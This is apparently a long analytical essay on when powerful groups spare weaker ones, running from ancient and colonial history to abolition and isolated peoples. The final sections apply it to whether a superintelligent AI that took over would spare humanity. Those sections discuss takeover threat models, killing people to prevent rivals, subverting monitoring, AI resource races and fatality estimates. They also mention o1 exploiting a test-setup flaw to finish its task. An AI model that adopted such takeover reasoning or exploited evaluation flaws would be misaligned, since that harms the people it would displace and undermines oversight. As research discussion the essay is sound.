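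The dates help separate the two explanations. Stimson opposed the Morgenthau Plan in 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally, and his letter to Roosevelt does not mention a Soviet threat. Governments also agreed that year to create the International Monetary Fund. The Cold War therefore can't explain why the United States first turned away from the plan or began to build institutions. It better explains the timing and scale of the aid. Truman's government presented Marshall's programme to Congress partly as a defence against communism, and Congress passed it soon after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. Ikenberry can also point out that NATO outlived the Soviet Union, although an alliance may survive because its members see no reason to end it.

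### Ashoka's remorse

The Indian emperor Ashoka may have changed his behaviour because he felt guilty. Around 260 BC he conquered Kalinga, a region on India's east coast. In an inscription known as the Thirteenth Rock Edict, he says that his forces deported 150,000 people and killed 100,000, and that many times that number also died. He says he regrets this suffering and now prefers to win people over through *dhamma*, or right conduct.

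After conquering Kalinga, Ashoka issued an edict that gave the number of people killed and expressed his remorse, which few conquerors have done. But almost everything we know about that remorse comes from his own inscriptions, and later Buddhist legends explain his conversion without mentioning the war. He kept Kalinga, and the edict doesn't mention sending the deported people home. In it, he also warns the forest peoples that he can still punish them despite his remorse. His masons left this edict out of the inscriptions in Kalinga and carved others that told officials to treat the inhabitants fairly.

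Ashoka seems to have stopped conquering his neighbours, and he left the kingdoms of the far south independent. This supports his claim of remorse, but he already ruled most of the subcontinent and may have had little to gain from another war. His remorse may have been both sincere and useful for governing people who had reason to hate him.

### How much self-interest explains

| Case | What the victor could gain from restraint | What self-interest leaves unexplained | How much it explains |
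|---|---|---|---|
| Mytilene, 427 BC | Rent, and support from common people in other cities | Why the Athenians regretted their first vote | Most of it |
| Athens, 404 BC | A counterweight to Thebes | Whether gratitude for the Persian wars also mattered | Probably most of it |
| Rejection of the Morgenthau Plan, 1944 | Trade, and a lower risk of another war | Stimson's objection to condemning a people to servitude, and the public's dislike of the plan | Most of it |
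| Aid to West Germany and Japan | Lower relief costs, trade and allies | Very little | Nearly all of it |
| Kalinga, about 260 BC | Obedience in a conquered province | Why Ashoka published the death toll | Unclear |

To count as magnanimity with no expected return, a case must meet a much stricter test. The victor must have been able to destroy the losers safely and had a reason to want to. It must also have expected nothing in return, including labour, trade, allies, a reputation that would encourage the next enemy to surrender, or protection if it later lost a war. Ideally, someone other than the victor recorded what happened. None of the cases in the table clearly passes. Britain's long campaign against the slave trade is a stronger candidate for sacrifice on behalf of strangers, but the people it helped were not defeated enemies.

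Victors who spared enemies as part of a bargain sometimes also showed mercy that gained them little. When the Muslim ruler Saladin besieged Jerusalem in 1187, he at first threatened to avenge the massacre that crusaders had committed there in 1099. The Christian commander answered that his men would kill their Muslim prisoners and wreck the Islamic holy places before they died, and Saladin agreed to let the inhabitants buy their freedom. After taking the city, he also released many people who couldn't pay, though thousands of others became slaves. A Christian chronicle records these releases, so the account doesn't come only from his own side. Saladin gave up ransom money and gained little in Jerusalem, although he still had other Christian towns to capture and may have wanted them to hear of his mercy.

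## Did conscience and law inside the stronger group protect anyone?

Saladin could release prisoners because he was in command. More often, people who pitied a weaker group were a minority inside the stronger one, and they had to persuade or overrule others who profited from the harm. Some succeeded, although the people they defended could offer little or nothing in return.

### Las Casas and the New Laws

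In December 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, told the colonists of Hispaniola that they were in mortal sin for working the Taíno to death. The colonists demanded that he take it back, but he preached the same message a week later. King Ferdinand was angry at first but then asked his advisers to look into the matter. The resulting Laws of Burgos (1512) set rules for food, rest and religious teaching, but they let colonists keep their encomienda workers.

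Bartolomé de las Casas held such workers himself until 1514, when he gave them up. He campaigned for native people until his death in 1566, though early on he proposed replacing native workers with enslaved Africans, which he later regretted. He helped persuade the emperor Charles V to issue the New Laws in November 1542. These banned enslaving native people for any reason, even as punishment for rebellion. Officials and churchmen had to give up their encomiendas at once. Nobody could grant new ones, and the crown would take over each existing one when its holder died, so the system would have ended within about a generation.

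Charles also had selfish reasons to agree. Hereditary encomiendas could have turned the conquerors into a nobility an ocean away from his control, and the crown gained the tribute of any village it took over.

When Peru's first viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing the laws, the settlers rebelled. They gathered behind Gonzalo Pizarro, whose brother had conquered the Incas, and killed the viceroy in battle in January 1546. In Mexico, the official sent to enforce the laws saw how angry the settlers were and suspended the most unpopular ones. Charles gave in too. In October 1545, before the viceroy was killed, he repealed the rule that ended an encomienda when its holder died. Pedro de la Gasca, the priest he sent to recover Peru, used the repeal and promises of pardon to win over Pizarro's followers. He executed Pizarro in 1548 and rewarded settlers who had changed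 sides with new encomiendas.

The ban on slavery survived, and judges in Mexico and Central America freed several thousand native slaves around 1550. In 1549 the crown stopped encomienda holders from demanding labour as tribute, though officials then made villages supply workers in other ways. Colonists went on enslaving people on the edges of the empire, such as in Chile.

Settlers in Peru later offered Philip II, Charles's son, a huge sum to make their encomiendas permanent. Las Casas and his allies answered with an offer from native lords, who promised to beat any settler bid by 100,000 ducats. Philip never made the encomiendas permanent. By then, the people Las Casas defended had money to offer, so conscience alone doesn't explain the outcome.

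### Distant governments and local settlers

Other European governments tried to restrain their colonists and had similar trouble. In 1609 the Portuguese crown declared all the native people of Brazil free. The colonists rioted, and a 1611 law again let them enslave captives taken in "just" wars. In 1763 Britain barred its American colonists from settling west of the Appalachian Mountains, partly because frontier wars were expensive, but thousands crossed the mountains anyway.

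A king or minister in Europe could more easily be generous, since he didn't want the land or workers for himself. But his orders took months to arrive, and the officials who had to enforce them often held land or workers too, or feared the settlers. Charles V could replace a disobedient official, but he had nobody to replace the Spaniards of Peru, and the government depended on settlers like them to defend its colonies and make them profitable.

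A government closer to the frontier did no better if it answered to the settlers. In 1830 the United States Congress passed a law to move Native American nations west of the Mississippi, despite a large petition campaign against it. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 102 votes to 97, so three members could have defeated it by changing sides. Two years later the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it. In 1838 the army forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave, and perhaps 4,000 of them died. Nearly half the House and most of the Supreme Court had sided with the Cherokee, but Georgia's settlers wanted their land, as California's settlers later wanted the Yuki's.

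Britain did eventually overrule its slaveholders in the Caribbean. The slaveholders lived among a much larger enslaved population and relied on British troops for protection, so they couldn't rebel as the settlers of Peru had. But they could still ignore rules about how to treat the people they enslaved. After years of trying regulation, Parliament gave up on it and abolished slavery itself in 1833. It paid the owners £20 million and made the people they had enslaved keep working for them as "apprentices". The owners treated them no better, and after another wave of petitions Parliament ended apprenticeship in 1838.

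### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

Emancipation was part of a longer British effort that Kaufmann and Pape (1999), in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, call the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. They count an action only if the government justifies it on moral grounds and it leaves the country's own citizens worse off on balance. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 per cent of the captives taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament banned British subjects from the slave trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to make other countries stop. About 5,000 British people died in the effort, mostly from disease.

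| Cost to Britain, 1808–67 | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Lost slave trade, including goods sold to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slaveholders | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Patrols, courts and diplomacy | 0.05% |
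| Total, as Kaufmann and Pape give it | 1.78% |

The items in the table add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may have already counted as part of the slave trade.

A bigger problem is that the patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only about a thirty-fifth of the total. Most of the rest is business that Britain would supposedly have done if it had kept trading in slaves and using their labour, and nobody can know how much. It also seems odd to count lost profits from the slave trade as a sacrifice for its victims. But these profits matter when we ask what a powerful group will give up, because colonists in Peru and Georgia refused to give up theirs.

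Some historians have argued that Britain lost little from abolition. Eric Williams claimed in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline and that abolition suited British capitalism. Kaufmann and Pape reply that sugar production reached a record in 1805, and that Britain's share of the world's sugar then fell from 55 per cent to 15 per cent by 1850. At least some supporters of abolition expected to lose business. The 769 makers of knives and tools in Sheffield who petitioned against the slave trade in 1789 predicted that they would lose exports to Africa.

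By the mid-eighteenth century, most people in Britain thought slavery was wrong, but they did nothing about it. Abolition became a political cause mainly through Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, who worshipped outside the Church of England. They saw the slaveholders, the aristocracy and the established church as parts of one corrupt system, and they feared that God would punish England for it. Kaufmann and Pape conclude that these people accepted high costs because they wanted to save their own country, and that concern for Africans alone would not have been enough. Many abolitionists had little respect for African cultures.

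Dissenters were never a majority, so they needed help from politicians who cared less about abolition. In 1807 the conservative elite was under pressure to show that it listened to the public. Abolition was easier for it to accept than a wider right to vote, because most of the losses would fall overseas. After electoral reform in 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of voters. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties was only 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, so neither could safely offend them. Kaufmann and Pape call this alliance a "saintly logroll", because the politicians accepted the activists' programme without being able to count on their votes for anything else, whereas in an ordinary political deal each side votes for what the other wants.

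This influence had limits. In 1846 Parliament stopped favouring sugar from British colonies, although it was obvious that cheaper foreign sugar would increase the demand for slaves in Cuba and Brazil. By the late 1840s, slave traders were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, nearly as many as at the trade's peak.

Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that at one point more than 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery patrol. Over the whole campaign, the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The largest drop came after Brazil passed a law against the trade in September 1850. Kaufmann and Pape give Britain much of the credit for that too, because its warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships in June. Persuasion had achieved little in Brazil,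 which had agreed in 1826 to end the trade but continued it.

Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and the slaveholders' brutal response, which included burning churches, disgusted many people in Britain. The revolt also gave Parliament a practical reason to end slavery, since putting down another would have been expensive. The abolition campaign harmed some Africans as well. *Unanticipated consequences of "humanitarian intervention"* (2010) describes it as largely successful, but only after corrections that had far-reaching effects of their own. Britain took Lagos in 1861, and its naval stations later gave it a way into the interior when Europeans divided up Africa.

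Kaufmann and Pape admit they can't test their theory on the case they used to build it, and they know of no other moral campaign that clearly cost a country as much.

### Who belongs to the nation

The Dissenters acted because they thought slavery disgraced England. Leaders' ideas about their own country may also affect whether they try to destroy a minority within it. Straus's *Making and Unmaking Nations* compares five African countries that had broadly similar crises. Genocide took place in Rwanda and Sudan but not in Côte d'Ivoire, Mali or Senegal. Straus did fieldwork and built a database of presidential speeches from 1960 to 2005 to see how leaders had described the nation long before the crisis. Hindsight was less of a problem than in Harff's work on exclusionary ideology, because the speakers didn't know which countries would have a genocide.

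Straus argues that leaders facing a grave threat choose genocide only if two things are true, according to *War, Leadership, and Genocide in Modern Africa*, Sangam's review of his book. The leaders must already think of the country as belonging to one part of its population, and they must see another group as the source of the danger. Straus calls ideas about whom the country belongs to "founding narratives". Since about 1960, Rwanda's leaders had presented the state as the achievement of a Hutu revolution. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army invaded in 1990, the leaders could treat every Tutsi as an enemy of the nation. Sudan's rulers had defined their country as Arab and Islamic.

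The three negative cases also had armed conflicts. Senegal has faced a separatist rebellion in its southern region of Casamance since 1982, but its first president, Léopold Senghor, had described the nation as a mixture of peoples. In Mali, soldiers massacred Tuareg and Arab civilians during a rebellion in the early 1990s, but the government negotiated and took former rebels into the army.

Côte d'Ivoire came closest to genocide. In the 1990s its politicians promoted *ivoirité*, an idea that cast doubt on whether many northerners and people of immigrant descent were true citizens. Civil war divided the country in 2002, and about 3,000 people died after a disputed election in 2010. But the killing never became a campaign to destroy a group. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, president from 1960 to 1993, had spent decades praising dialogue and welcoming immigrants, and Straus thinks this legacy restrained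 later leaders.

Besides ideas, Straus's explanation in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Killing Campaigns* includes how much of a threat leaders think they face and whether the economy gives them a reason to keep violence down. Côte d'Ivoire depended on cocoa exports and on migrants to grow the crop, so a campaign of violence against the migrants would have ruined the government's income. Harff's result for trade is consistent with this.

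Straus can't fully separate these causes with five countries. Rwanda's rebels were strong enough to take the capital, whereas the Casamance rebels never threatened Senegal's, so Senegal's leaders may have held back because they weren't very frightened. French and United Nations troops were also in Côte d'Ivoire. Still, his comparison makes it harder to believe that civil war alone leads to genocide, and it suggests that an inclusive idea of the nation helps mainly if it's in place before the crisis. It wouldn't have helped the Taíno or the Herero, because their conquerors never considered them part of the nation.

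### How mass killing ends

The World Peace Foundation's *How Mass Atrocities End* summarizes studies of Guatemala, Burundi, Indonesia, Sudan and South Sudan, Bosnia, and Iraq. It finds that national politics influenced how the killing ended more than foreign policy or intervention did. Before the 1990s, most of these campaigns ended because the killers had achieved their goals. In Guatemala, the army carried out most of its mass killing of Maya people between 1981 and 1983 and stopped once it had secured control of the state. The peace agreement came more than a decade later and left the Maya as marginalized as before.

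This is evidence that domestic politics mattered, but much weaker evidence that domestic conscience did. The killers usually stopped when violence no longer served their interests. Indonesia shows how a reformer could help. After the dictator Suharto fell in 1998, his successor, B. J. Habibie, tried to liberalize the state, which divided the government. East Timor's leaders took advantage of this, with help from activists abroad and the threat of an Australian military force, and the territory became independent. Papua, another region with a separatist movement, had no such foreign support, and Indonesia's government and army decided to give up no more territory.

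Foreign forces had mixed results. In Darfur, a small group of African Union monitors and a ceasefire helped reduce the violence, but the much larger United Nations force that followed did not. In Bosnia, NATO's bombing in 1995 helped break the siege of Sarajevo, but by then the Bosnian Serbs were also losing ground and regional alliances had changed.

The choice of cases probably understates the effect of outside force. Vietnam's invasion ended the Khmer Rouge's killing in Cambodia in 1979, and Rwanda's genocide ended when the rebels won the war. But neither army acted mainly out of pity for strangers. The Khmer Rouge had been raiding Vietnam, and the Rwandan rebels were fighting for power in their own country and to save their own people.

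### Reserved land in the United States

Protection is easier to win when the stronger group gives up little to provide it. The United States government holds about 56 million acres in trust for Native American nations and individuals, roughly 2.5 per cent of the country's land. This land has helped many nations survive. Native nations held about 138 million acres in 1887, when Congress passed a law to divide reservations into family plots and sell what it called surplus land. By 1934 about 48 million acres were left. Many of the law's supporters were reformers who called themselves friends of the Indian and believed that private farms would help Native people prosper. Their concern was often sincere, but the law they supported gave settlers the land they wanted.

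A reservation also became much less secure when someone found something valuable on it. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, to the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land.

### Leaving isolated peoples alone

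Brazil and India have gone further with a few small peoples who avoid outsiders. For much of the twentieth century, Brazil sent scouts to make peaceful contact with such peoples. Superinteressante's *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?* reports that half of a people commonly died within a year of contact, even when the scouts brought doctors and medicine. Sydney Possuelo, who took part in contact with seven peoples, saw disease and the loss of land follow every time. He has said that a scout's glory should be to defend a people he will never see. In 1987 he and other officials persuaded the government to stop seeking contact and to keep intruders away instead.

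Some anthropologists disagree with this policy. Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that small isolated groups are unlikely to survive in the long run, and that well-planned contact would be safer than an accidental meeting with a logger or miner. Better medical care might prevent many of the deaths that Possuelo saw. But a government that can't keep loggers out may not be able to provide years of medical care in a remote forest either, and the groups have shown that they want to be left alone.

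Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 such peoples or groups in ten countries, 124 of them in Brazil. Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, Funai, has 114 records of isolated groups but has confirmed only 29. Survival International, which campaigns for these peoples, estimates that logging threatens nearly 65 per cent of the groups, mining more than 40 per cent, and drug gangs more than 30 per cent. It warns that almost half could disappear within ten years if nobody stops the present threats. This prediction can only be rough, because so many of the groups are unconfirmed.

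The Brazilian government accepted the principle of no contact much faster than it protected the land. Levi (2026), in *Vitória*, reports that workers finished marking the boundaries of the Kawahiva people's territory more than 27 years after officials confirmed that the Kawahiva existed. The territory still needed the president's signature, and land grabbers, loggers and powerful politicians all wanted it.

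In November 2026 a group of Awá people came out of the forest in Maranhão, in north-eastern Brazil, and accepted food from their Guajajara neighbours. According to dnoticias.pt's *Brasil monta sala de crise após contacto de indígenas isolados* (2026), Brazil's minister for Indigenous peoples, Eloy Terena, said it might be a call for help, because illegal loggers and miners can trap isolated groups in a shrinking area. The Awá then went back into the forest. Volunteer Guajajara guards have helped protect them by closing 70 illegal roads in the territory the two peoples share.

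India leaves the Sentinelese alone on North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal. T. N. Pandit, an anthropologist who first visited in 1967, told Survival International that officials spent years bringing gifts while the islanders made it clear the visits weren't welcome. He says the government stopped the visits after 1991 because it didn't want to disturb the islanders' lives for no purpose. The Sentinelese also defend themselves. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, and India has kept its policy.

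### When the land is worth more

About 500 kilometres to the south, the mostly uncontacted Shompen live on Great Nicobar, where the same government plans to build a large port. Outlook India's *Great Nicobar Project* reports that the government has approved the use of 166 square kilometres of forest, about 18 per cent of the island. The chief of the island's tribal council signed a certificate of consent but withdrew it in November 2022, saying nobody had properly explained the plan to him. Survival International cites genocide scholars who warn that the project could destroy the Shompen.

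A retired civil servant, Meena Gupta, has challenged the project in court. The government argued that she had no right to sue because she doesn't live on the islands and the affected peoples had not authorized her. It has also opposed letting four Nicobarese residents join the case. In October 2026 India's Supreme Court refused to stop Gupta's case and asked the High Court in Calcutta to hear it in late November. Raghav, in *Great Nicobar project*, explains that this order was procedural and did not decide whether the project is legal. But it shows how the law can give an outsider some power to act for people who can't come to court themselves.

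India's government regards Great Nicobar, where the Shompen live, as strategically important, but it has no comparable use for North Sentinel. The concern of a few officials was therefore enough to protect the Sentinelese, but may not be enough to protect the Shompen. Where protection was expensive, as in the British Caribbean, its supporters needed votes that politicians couldn't do without and a government strong enough to enforce the result. Las Casas had a king's support, but the king couldn't make the settlers of Peru comply. The Cherokee's supporters had a court ruling, but neither Georgia nor the president would carry it out.

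## Which of these conditions would hold for a superintelligent AI?

People disagree over whether a superintelligent AI that controlled the Earth would leave humanity alone, as India leaves the Sentinelese. They usually start by imagining a takeover, in which AI systems with goals their developers didn't intend gain effectively all power. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so both sides rely on argument, some arithmetic and historical analogies.

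### Why Soares and Yudkowsky expect extinction

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long warned that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them.

People would be in the way. Living things contain energy that the AI could use. Soares recalls, but hasn't rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. He accepts that this is tiny compared with the Sun's output, but an indifferent AI could use both, and would burn the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it took. If it also surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

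People could also build a second superintelligence that rivals the first. Soares thinks the AI would find it easier to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The AI also wouldn't need people as workers or trading partners. The number of horses fell sharply after the car arrived. Cows have survived partly because nobody can yet turn their raw materials into something more useful than a cow, and laboratory-grown meat may change that. An AI that could rearrange the atoms of a human body into a better trading partner would have no economic reason to keep the human.

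Settlers in Queensland and California also wanted what the inhabitants had and saw little use for their labour, so this reasoning has historical precedents. It applies only to an AI that doesn't care about people at all, however. Many horses are alive today because people enjoy having them around, and Soares agrees that an AI that felt the same way about humans wouldn't kill them. But he thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

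### How the conditions change as the AI gains power

An AI that had just begun to seize power would probably still need people to run power stations and chip factories, and people might be able to defeat it. Later, it might not need anyone, so most of the historical conditions would have different effects at different times.

| Condition | While the AI still depends on people | Once it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
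| Threat | People might shut it down | People could threaten it only by building another superintelligence |
| Wanted resources | It needs electricity and computers that people also use | It could use the whole Earth, but also the rest of the solar system |
| Useful labour | People keep its machines running | Machines do nearly everything better |
| Replacement cost | High, because it has few robots | Low |
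| Rivals and onlookers | Governments and other AIs could offer people an alliance | Other AIs might force it to hurry |
| Internal dissent | Its developers and users may object | Any dissent would have to come from AIs |
| Cost of sparing people | Possibly high, since they can resist | Perhaps a billionth of its resources, or less |

Killing people to prevent them from building a rival would be an example of what Moses calls permanent security, because the victims would not yet have committed the offence. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who thinks Soares is overconfident, answered in a comment that a powerful AI would have ways to be safe that took fewer resources. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity much lower than one in a billion. Another commenter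 suggested assigning several superintelligent police to each person, which wouldn't take many resources compared with keeping that person alive. Soares expected people to try to subvert any such monitoring and asked why an AI would leave "clever antagonists" behind it.

Christiano seems right about an AI with an overwhelming lead. He also points out that a weaker AI would be more dangerous in this respect. It might carry out threats to make governments back down, or killing people might be the only way it could be sure they wouldn't stop it. Hazlett's and MacDonald's work suggests that weak human governments were often more dangerous too.

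It is harder to say how much of the Earth an AI would want. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that if even selfish humans can set aside large areas for conservation, a superintelligence is unlikely to see people as competitors for the resources it needs. But reserves have been safest where nobody found gold. An AI's industry would also have to start on Earth, however much material there is elsewhere. Christiano thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere.

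Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that AIs would not settle for a few gigawatts each. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems such as curing cancer, and he expects persistent AIs to keep looking for more resources. His example of such persistence is o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Testers asked it to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a mistake in the testing system's setup, used it to start the program and made the program print the text.

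That is persistence at an assigned task, which is very different from wanting all the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky's point about competition is stronger. If there are many superintelligences and one wants to keep growing, those with modest goals can protect the Earth only if they are willing and able to stop it.

### Would it need human workers?

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) compares a superintelligence to feudal lords and predatory governments, which took a great deal from people much weaker than themselves but rarely took everything. Power and bad goals would not be enough to bring disaster, because the AI's treatment of people would also depend on its incentives, such as whether they can credibly punish it, how productive they are, and whether it has a long-term stake in their future. An AI that expects to live off people for centuries has a reason to leave them enough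 to keep producing. The rubber companies' agents in the Congo had no such reason because they would be gone in a few years.

This reasoning works only if people can supply something more efficiently than the AI could get it elsewhere. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

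Economists might reply with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in which a productive country needs 26 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and a less productive country needs 50. The first country could instead make 60 buns and 15 hot dogs while the second makes 45 hot dogs. If they then trade 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, each has the same food as before, but the first has worked only 25 hours and the second 45.

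But the example assumes that both populations survive and keep what they own. Suppose a person produces 5 units of wealth a year, and the land and energy that keep them alive could run machines producing 100. Trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the land and energy is worth up to 95 units more than trading. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Native Americans, whose labour wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than their land.

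A Jamaican planter could work people to death as long as slave ships brought replacements, and an AI with robot factories could replace human workers even more easily. Until it had those factories, it would have a reason to keep at least its skilled workers alive. The optimistic *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* describes slavery as a poor way to get labour. If so, an AI would be less likely to enslave us, but it would also lack the reason Russian landowners had for keeping their serfs alive, which was that they needed their labour.

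### Rivals, onlookers and dissenters

Rivalry between powerful groups has sometimes saved the defeated. Sparta spared Athens partly to balance Thebes. Christiano expects rivalry between AIs to do the opposite, and considers it the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Expanding a few days faster would hardly change the total resources AIs could eventually obtain, but it could give one AI a much larger share. An AI in such a contest might use everything people need to live in order to avoid losing. A rival would have little reason to protect people who had nothing to offer it.

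Some writers hope that more distant onlookers would give an AI a reason to spare us. Aliens who care about creatures like us might pay an AI for having kept us alive. Christiano also suggests that people who had built safe AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that behave kindly. A real AI might then spare people in case it was being tested this way. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he calls one of the more elaborate theories "mumbojumbo". The nearest historical parallel is probably the Melians, who warned Athens that it might one day need mercy itself but were not saved by the warning.

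In stronger groups, dissenters with votes or a ruler's support could protect weaker people. An AI with one consistent set of goals would contain no dissenters. Christiano thinks AIs may instead have many conflicting preferences, much as a society does, and that a small share of those preferences might be kind. The kind preferences wouldn't have to prevail in every conflict if satisfying them took few enough resources.

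### The price of sparing the Earth

Yudkowsky worked out how much sunlight an AI would lose by leaving a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6.4 million metres, 150 billion metres away. Its share of the sunlight is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with a radius of 150 billion metres:

π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

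This is about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give a particular stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

People could survive on much less sunlight than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI kind enough to spare the planet could also probably redirect some light to it at low cost, as a commenter observes in *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*

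The AI might lose more from delay than from lost sunlight. The universe is expanding, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer galaxies. Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Storing people only as digital copies might use about a trillionth.

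Native nations kept some of their land partly because they fought, signed treaties and had supporters among American citizens. The United States now holds about 2.5 per cent of its land in trust for them, which is what remained after settlers had taken nearly everything else. Although settlers badly wanted land, the share they left is some 55 million times the share of the Sun's light that falls on the Earth. This alone doesn't make a superintelligence likely to leave us that light, because the small sacrifice required of settlers was not enough by itself to protect Native nations.

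Suppose that sparing people would take a share *c* of an AI's resources, and that *w* is the largest share it would give up to do so. The AI spares them only if *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is a billionth, a *w* of one millionth is a thousand times what is needed, but if *w* is zero, the AI won't spare them however small *c* is.

Even an AI with a positive *w* might not spare people if something else competes for the same resource. If it is racing a rival, a month's delay to spare them might make it lose a hundredth of everything, and valuing them at a millionth would no longer be enough. The AI might also want the Earth in particular. Christiano's example is an AI that wants to turn the planet into a giant data centre. If it valued that at two millionths of its resources and people at one millionth, it would not leave the planet to them, however many other planets it owned.

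### Would an AI care about us at all?

The disagreement is therefore largely about residual kindness, a small weight that a powerful agent gives to what weaker agents want. Christiano argues that humans have it, and believes we would collectively give much more than a millionth of our resources to protect the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on treating fictional characters well and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost far more than a millionth of its income, although pity wasn't the campaigners' only motive.

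Humans are the only highly intelligent species we can examine, so Christiano finds it strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness than we do. Developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward them for at least appearing kind. The objection he finds most convincing is that evolution shaped human kindness before people were clever enough to see when it didn't benefit them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. He thinks this would remove its kindness only if being kind was a disadvantage during training. He still thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

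Our treatment of animals makes Christiano's argument less comforting. He believes people care a little about what cows actually want, but we still kill cows for cheap meat. At most, this kind of concern protects the weak when the strong have almost nothing to gain from harming them.

Soares answered that caring about weak agents can take many forms, most of which don't keep us alive and well. He might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same money could help the fish develop until they understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to turn us into something it liked better.

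In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky describe other ways in which an AI's concern could go wrong:

- It might grant every wish within a fixed budget of energy, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.
- It might govern people forever by the moral standards of the 2020s.
- It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

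They offer these as illustrations and expect the reality to be stranger. They distinguish an AI with some humanlike preferences from one that has the full set of human values but gives them little weight, and they think only the second would leave people a small but good future.

Soares has a good argument that an AI's concern for us could go badly wrong, and history gives it some support. Richard Pratt cared about Native American children and founded a boarding school to remove everything Native about them. Respect for what a weaker people wants, such as India's decision to stop visiting the Sentinelese, is rarer in the record than attempts to improve a people against its will. Soares also guesses that an AI's concern would usually end with everyone dead, but most of Pratt's pupils lived, and Soares gives less reason to believe this second claim.

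### How many people might die?

If misaligned AIs take over, Greenblatt expects about half of the people then alive to die and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts it as a death if an AI changes someone against their will into a very different person, or copies their mind into a computer when they wouldn't have accepted this. He calls his estimates speculative and low-effort, but they are still useful because they show which assumptions matter most.

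| Cause | Deaths short of extinction | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth makes the Earth unlivable | A further 10 per cent chance that a large share of people die | 15 per cent |
| Killing during the takeover, or to keep power afterwards | About 25 per cent of people on average, if industry hasn't already caused extinction | 5 per cent |
| The AI actively wants people dead | A further 4 per cent chance of many deaths | 4 per cent |

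The three extinction figures add up to 24 per cent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

Greenblatt thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. But he sees a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept any delay, might be competing with one another, or might never get round to something so unimportant to them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He raises this to about 75 per cent because some AIs might care more than slightly, or might not want fast industrial growth.

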